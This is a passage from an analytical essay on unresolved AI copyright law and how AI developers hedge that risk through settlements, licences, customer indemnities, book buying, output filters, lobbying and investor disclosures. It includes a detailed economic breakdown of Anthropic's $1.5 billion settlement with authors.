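Morrison Foerster also saw judges moving towards a consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. Mills, by contrast, read the Third Circuit's ruling as a general rule against unlicensed training wherever a licensing market exists. If the firm is right, the generative cases will mostly agree, with only Ross standing apart because it involved a direct competitor, and the Court will have less reason to step in. If Mills is right, the first appeals court victory for a chatbot developer will create a real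 circuit split, and the 55% chance that the Court accepts a generative case is too low.

The evidence on Judge Stein's timing also conflicts, though less sharply. Axios reported in September that he was expected to rule "in the coming months" on whether the case should go to trial in 2027, and Hendrix wrote in November that Stein would soon take up the question. Both reports are compatible with the early date of March 2027, but Stein's own record suggests the middle date or later.

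Copyright lawyers told Law360 to expect early tests of the Third Circuit's reasoning. They are probably right about trial courts, where a party can cite a new precedent within days, but their prediction doesn't help much in estimating when another appeals court will accept or reject the reasoning. Kalshi's contract on the Supreme Court taking an AI copyright case before 2027 now has almost no chance of paying out, because Ross's petition isn't due until March.

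### Using the same method for output cases

The method also applies well to claims that a chatbot copied someone's work. The same motions before Judge Stein cover these claims, so the dates in the OpenAI table apply to them too. He could still send these claims to trial even if he decides the training question himself.

Jason Allen's suit over his Midjourney picture is easier to forecast because the Copyright Office has little reason to settle. The median civil appeal in the Tenth Circuit takes 11.6 months, according to U.S. Courts. If the Colorado judge rules by mid-2027, the Tenth Circuit could give a binding answer on whether detailed prompts can make someone an author in the second half of 2028. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler's case is only weak evidence that it would refuse Allen's, because Thaler claimed no human contribution.

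Claims over defamation and injuries to users have no single final court, so a forecaster would need a separate estimate for each state's highest court. The chance of settlement would lower each estimate substantially, since a family that accepts an offer usually has no co-plaintiff to continue the appeal. Section 230 could follow the same route as fair use, but no appeals court yet has a case that directly raises whether it protects a chatbot's own words, so even the early date for an answer would be a guess.

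## How do AI companies plan while the law is unsettled?

AI companies may have to wait until the 2030s for a Supreme Court ruling on AI training, and they may never get one. In the meantime they are settling claims, buying licences, changing their data sources and asking governments for favourable rules. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This is the best documented of these choices because the terms of a class settlement are public.

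### What Anthropic bought

The two sides announced the deal on 26 August 2025, shortly before the deadline for gathering factual evidence, according to the *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026). Judge Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September, and Courthouse News quotes him saying "I don't see how you can get a better deal". After he retired, his successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, pressed the authors' lawyers to justify their fees before she gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

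The terms appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The deal covers 482,460 listed books, each with a timely copyright registration, at about $3,000 a book. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of them. AI Law Wiki lists payments of $300 million in October 2025, $300 million after final approval, $450 million by September 2026 and a final $450 million by September 2027.

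Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to withdraw or retrain any model. It told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on the two pirate libraries in the case. Tod Cohen, a lawyer at Manatt, Phelps & Phillips who was not involved, called the deal a partial victory for that reason in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*.

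The authors gave up only their claims over past copying of the listed books as inputs. They can still sue over anything Claude produces, and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. Owners of 1,802 books opted out in time, and some have filed their own suits. At statutory damages rates, those books alone could cost Anthropic between $1.4 million and $270 million.

### Why settle after winning on training?

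In June 2025 Alsup ruled that training was fair use but left the pirated library for trial. In July he certified a class, which raised the maximum statutory damages from $1.5 million, for three authors with ten books between them, to billions, for hundreds of thousands of books. The trial was set for December.

Anthropic said it was under "inordinate pressure" to settle and faced more than $1 trillion in damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. That figure is roughly the seven million pirated copies multiplied by the $150,000 maximum per work. It overstates the risk, and the final list is a better basis for an estimate, because many of the copies were duplicates or books whose owners had not registered them in time.

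| Average award per book | Total for 482,460 books | Compared with the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (minimum if the infringer had no reason to know) | $96 million | 6% |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million | 24% |
| $3,109 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion | 100% |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion | 9.6 times |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | $72.4 billion | 48 times |

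The $200 rate was unlikely for a company that knew it was using pirate sites. But a judge might well have cut a $72 billion verdict, since Martínez-Olguín noted that courts have questioned whether huge statutory awards to a large class are constitutional.

A trial would have cost Anthropic as much as the settlement if

p × N × A + C = $1.5 billion,

where p is the chance that the class wins, N is the number of books, A is the average award and C is the cost of the trial and appeals. Suppose C is $50 million. If the class was certain to win, the break-even award is $1.45 billion ÷ 482,460, or about $3,000 a book. If the class had an 80% chance, it is about $3,760.

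Alsup had described $750 as the most common award in copyright cases, so Anthropic could reasonably have hoped to pay much less at trial than in the settlement. But if the class was sure to win and the jury would otherwise have awarded $750 a book, a 7.7% chance of $30,000 a book was enough to make settling cheaper on average. For $150,000 a book, a 1.5% chance was enough. In the theory of settlement, this is a case of unequal stakes, where a defendant with far more to lose than the plaintiff settles even when it thinks its odds are good.

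A bad verdict would also have been hard to appeal. A losing defendant usually has to post a bond or other security to stop the winner from collecting during the appeal, and most companies of Anthropic's age could not have obtained a $14.5 billion bond in 2025. Anthropic had, however, asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification, and that request was fully briefed when the parties settled. A reversal would have reduced the case to a few authors, so by settling Anthropic gave up an unknown chance of paying almost nothing.

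Anthropic's settlement ended the case without an appeals ruling on either training or piracy. After final approval, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said the ruling that training on books is fair use "remains the law today", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). That overstates the reach of a single trial judge's opinion.

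The deal did not stop new suits. In August 2026, Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint* (2026) accused Anthropic of treating the $1.5 billion as "the cost of doing business" and put the company's valuation at $2 trillion. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) suggested that the deal could become a benchmark for other AI disputes. Other lawyers doubted that it would start a wave of settlements, because the authors suing Anthropic had won unusually strong rulings before trial. Those lawyers have so far been right about the largest case, in which OpenAI and Microsoft are still fighting the Times.

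### Licences

Buying a licence protects a company if courts later decide that training needs permission, at least for the works the licence covers. Most licences also provide things that fair use can't, such as clean files, a live feed of new articles, or the right to show long extracts in an answer, so their price reflects more than legal protection.

Few companies publish what they pay. The best-known figures come from press reports, and the few firm ones come from the sellers.

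| Deal | Date | Price | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Reddit | Early 2024 | About $60 million a year | Press report |
| Reddit's data licences as a group | January 2024 | $203 million over two to three years | Reddit's share-offering document |
| OpenAI and News Corp | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Press report |
| Microsoft and HarperCollins | November 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years | Offers to authors; the buyer's name from a press report |
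| Amazon and the New York Times | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Press report |

The HarperCollins deal is the easiest to compare with the Anthropic settlement, because it priced books individually and was specifically for training. The publisher asked authors for permission to license their books for three years and split the money equally with them. Anthropic paid about 62% of the HarperCollins price per book to compensate for piracy, and got no right to use the books in future. Probably few of the books in either group were bestsellers, and two deals are too few to establish a market rate, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that $3,000 was a punishing sum.

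Music companies have asked for changes to AI products as well as money. When Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, the two announced a new service that would keep users' creations inside the platform. Warner's deal with Suno a month later required Suno to replace its existing models with licensed ones and restrict downloads. The companies did not publish the price of either deal. For a music generator, withdrawing a popular model may cost more than the fee, and it would be hard to reverse if a court later ruled that the training had been lawful. Film studios have licensed less. Lionsgate agreed in September 2024 to let Runway, a maker of video generators, train a custom model on its films and television programmes, also for an undisclosed price.

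Journalists often describe licences as a way to avoid lawsuits. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement for AI Downloads* (2025) gives this as part of the reason for OpenAI's deals with publishers, and adds that Anthropic had disclosed no such deals by then. OpenAI has never accepted that it needed licences. In its public reply to the New York Times's lawsuit in January 2024, it wrote that "training is fair use" and that it let publishers opt out because that was the right thing to do.

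A developer that buys licences and then wins in court will have paid for copying it could have done for free. For OpenAI, the unnecessary expense would be about $50 million a year for News Corp's material, minus the value of the fresh articles and the right to display them. Most of these licences run for two to five years, so a company can let them lapse after a favourable ruling. A licence is therefore cheaper protection than a settlement, which a later court victory will not refund.

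### Covering customers' legal costs

A business that publishes text or pictures from a chatbot can be sued for copyright infringement, so some AI companies promise to defend their customers and pay any judgment or settlement. Adobe made this promise in June 2023 to business customers of its image generator. Microsoft followed in September, Google in October and OpenAI in November, and Anthropic added a similar promise to its commercial terms from January 2024.

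Microsoft's promise to protect customers from infringement claims applies only if the customer kept the product's content filters on and was not trying to infringe. Google made two separate promises, one for claims about its training data and one for claims about what its models generate. People using free consumer versions generally get no protection.

An indemnity protects the customer against the cost of losing a case over a model's output, but it adds to the developer's own risk by making the developer, in effect, an insurer. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the developer will pay about $10 million in total, and almost never more than $20 million. If one ruling decides them all, the developer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average is the same, but an ordinary insurer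 would want only the independent claims. Copyright claims over a single model are closer to the kind that one ruling decides.

If developers win the output cases, their promises will have cost them little more than legal fees. The promises have probably cost them little so far too, since copyright owners have mostly sued the developers, who made the models and have more money. But developers struggle to buy similar protection for themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and that one person familiar with the policy put the figure far lower. Even $300 million is less than the $362 million that Anthropic would have owed at the ordinary minimum.

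### Buying and scanning books

Anthropic changed how it obtained books before authors sued it. Its founders came from a research community that had paid little attention to copyright, according to Understanding AI, and one of them, Ben Mann, downloaded a pirated collection of 196,640 books in early 2021. In 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find a lawful way to acquire books in huge numbers. Turvey's team spent many millions of dollars on printed copies, often second-hand.

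According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Anthropic and Meta Decisions on Fair Use* (2025), Alsup held that storing scanned copies of purchased books was fair use. Buying books therefore protects a developer against a ruling like his on piracy, and it costs little. If buying and scanning a used book costs $10, the 482,460 books in the settlement would have cost about $4.8 million, roughly a three-hundredth of what Anthropic paid to settle the piracy claims. Even at $50 a book, the total would be about $24 million.

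Buying copies does not, however, protect a developer from a ruling that training itself needs permission. The buyer of a book doesn't get the right to reproduce it, which is why Ross could have paid for Westlaw subscriptions and still lost. If developers also win on piracy, as Meta largely did before Judge Chhabria, the money spent on copies will have been wasted, but the amount is trivial for a large company.

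Other changes have a similar drawback. OpenAI and Microsoft helped fund a Harvard project that released nearly a million public-domain books. Such books raise no copyright risk, but most are a century old, and a model trained only on them would have little information about the present. Since 2023 OpenAI has let websites block its crawler. In Europe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a code of practice in 2025 that commits them not to bypass paywalls or crawl known piracy sites. Meta refused to sign.

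### Filters

Developers also add software that stops a model from reproducing text it has memorised. GitHub's coding assistant can check its suggestions against public code and hide matches of about 150 characters or more. In January 2025 Anthropic, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed with the music publishers suing it to keep its existing safeguards against reciting lyrics and apply them to new models. Judge Lee approved the agreement.

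Filters help in both kinds of case because they reduce the number of infringing outputs and support the argument that a model transforms its training data. OpenAI's low count of verbatim reproductions serves the same purpose before Judge Stein.

An output filter takes engineering time and annoys users, since a crude one will also refuse a short quotation or a poem that is out of copyright. A working filter is also good evidence that a company could have stopped a user's copying, which helps a plaintiff prove vicarious liability. Copyright owners can also argue that a model needs a filter only because it holds their work in some form, which is close to what the Munich court decided about song lyrics. A filter still looks worth having, because a developer without one would face the same arguments with more infringing outputs to explain.

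### Asking governments for a rule

In October 2023 Anthropic told the Copyright Office that training was "quintessentially lawful", according to Radio X's *Facing UMG Lawsuit, Anthropic Tells Copyright Office* (2023). In March 2025 OpenAI and Google both asked the Trump administration to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted material. OpenAI warned that the United States could otherwise lose its lead to China. The Justice Department's later brief in the OpenAI cases took the developers' side, though nobody outside the department knows how much the lobbying influenced it.

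A favourable statute would protect a developer in every court at once, and it would also end most of the pending claims if Congress made it retroactive. Lobbying costs little compared with a settlement, and at worst it proves unnecessary because the company would have won anyway. A developer that asks Congress for an exception seems to concede that current law has none, so the American submissions mostly ask the government to preserve fair use.

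Developers abroad often have no such defence to preserve, so they have to ask openly for an exception, with mixed results. Japan and Singapore have statutes that permit a good deal of training. In December 2024 Britain proposed an exception that would have let copyright owners opt out, but it stopped treating this as its preferred option after writers and musicians protested. Australia ruled out an exception in October 2025.

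### What companies tell investors

A company must file a registration statement, or S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. Lawyers write it more cautiously than a press release because investors can sue over material misstatements in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, about four weeks after the Third Circuit ruled against Ross.

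*Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the filing's discussion of copyright. Anthropic says it believes in good faith that it is within the law, but warns that courts in the United States and elsewhere have not "authoritatively resolved" how some copyright doctrines apply to training. This is much more guarded than Sridhar's statement in July, and more accurate. The Third Circuit's opinion doesn't contradict that warning, because it binds only one circuit and concerned a search tool.

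Neither statement shows how likely Anthropic thinks it is to lose. Risk sections list anything that could go badly, and Anthropic's runs to nearly 100 pages, so a copyright warning there is almost no evidence of what the company expects. A change in the warning's wording between filings would be more useful.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is small beside its present finances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at about $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the settlement equals about eight days of revenue. In November Anthropic set a price range for its initial public offering that would raise around $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*.

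Investors care about legal claims whose cost is still unknown. In City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Tamlin Bason calls unresolved copyright litigation "a central risk to AI IPOs" because its cost is so hard to estimate. The article's inference that the two companies' exposure is starting to diverge is reasonable, since Anthropic has fixed the cost of its largest known claim while the publishers suing OpenAI list 10.8 million works. Anthropic still faces suits from music publishers, who describe the second one, in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, as probably among the largest non-class-action copyright cases ever filed.

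On the plaintiffs' side, the New York Times Company reports its AI litigation costs separately in its accounts. It spent $10.8 million in 2024, the first full year of its suit. A large publisher can afford that for a long time, and Amazon reportedly pays the Times about twice as much each year.

### When a lawsuit becomes a loss in the accounts

American accounting rules divide possible losses from a lawsuit by how likely they are.

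| The company's view of a loss | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Remote | Usually nothing |
| Reasonably possible (more than remote, less than likely) | Describe the claim in the notes, and estimate the loss or state that it can't |
| Probable, but the amount can't be estimated | The same |
| Probable, with a range of amounts | Record the best estimate; if no amount is better than another, record the lowest |
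| Probable, with a known amount | Record that amount |

Before any settlement talks, a company facing the claims against Anthropic might think a loss probable but have no estimate of what a jury would award. It would then record the low end, $362 million, and disclose that the loss could be far higher. On the day it agreed to pay $1.5 billion over two years, it would record the full amount, raising its recorded loss by about $1.14 billion even though its worst case had just fallen from $72 billion.

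So a jump in provisions can be good news, and a company without a provision may still believe that a loss is likely but impossible to estimate, which is easy to argue when no jury has ever set damages for AI training. Companies also have a reason to wait, because plaintiffs could learn from a specific provision roughly what the defendant expects to pay. Large companies usually report one total for all their legal disputes, which hides any single case. A company has much less discretion once it offers to settle, since accountants generally treat the amount offered as the least it expects to lose.

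The rules also generally don't require a company to disclose a possible claim that nobody has raised, unless the company thinks that someone will probably raise it and that a loss is reasonably possible. A developer that trained on millions of works may therefore disclose only the claims of the few owners who have sued.

### Prudent insurance, or evidence for the other side?

On one reading, this spending is ordinary caution. A developer with billions in revenue pays a small share of it to avoid an unlikely but ruinous loss in court, and also gets better data. The settlement figures support this reading, as does the companies' insistence that they are paying for access, for an end to litigation or for past piracy, and not because the law requires a licence.

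Copyright owners cite the same licensing deals as proof that a market for training data exists. On Mills's reading, the Third Circuit counted lost training licences against Ross, and the Texaco precedent, which Judge Stein must follow, also supports counting them. OpenAI's contract with News Corp is therefore useful to the Times, even though OpenAI denies needing it.

The HarperCollins deal is the strongest evidence for copyright owners because it set a price for training on ordinary books. News deals are weaker evidence because they combine training with the right to display current articles. The Anthropic settlement is weaker still, because it paid for keeping pirated copies and because federal evidence rules generally bar a party from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid. Developers can also argue that a few contracts with large publishers don't show that anyone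 could license the work of millions of scattered authors.

A licence might cost an AI developer more than its fee if it also raises the chance of losing in court. Damages in the OpenAI cases would be about $8.1 billion if every claimed work earned the statutory minimum, so one more prominent licence that raised the chance of losing by one percentage point would add about $81 million to the expected damages. That is more than OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp in a year. The true effect could be much smaller, because the first few deals had probably already established whatever a judge would infer from a licensing market. For the same reason, a company signing its first licence today adds little to the evidence but gets the licence's full protection. Each developer therefore has a reason to keep signing, even if developers as a group would have been better off with no deals.

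Licences that companies sign while cases are pending affect forecasts of who will win as well as when. In the OpenAI cases the evidence is already largely fixed, because an appeals court works from the trial court's record. In the labels' suit against Suno, summary judgment motions are not due until June 2027, and the labels can cite any licence that a music generator signs before then. The longer the later cases take, the harder it will be for a developer to argue that no market for training data exists.
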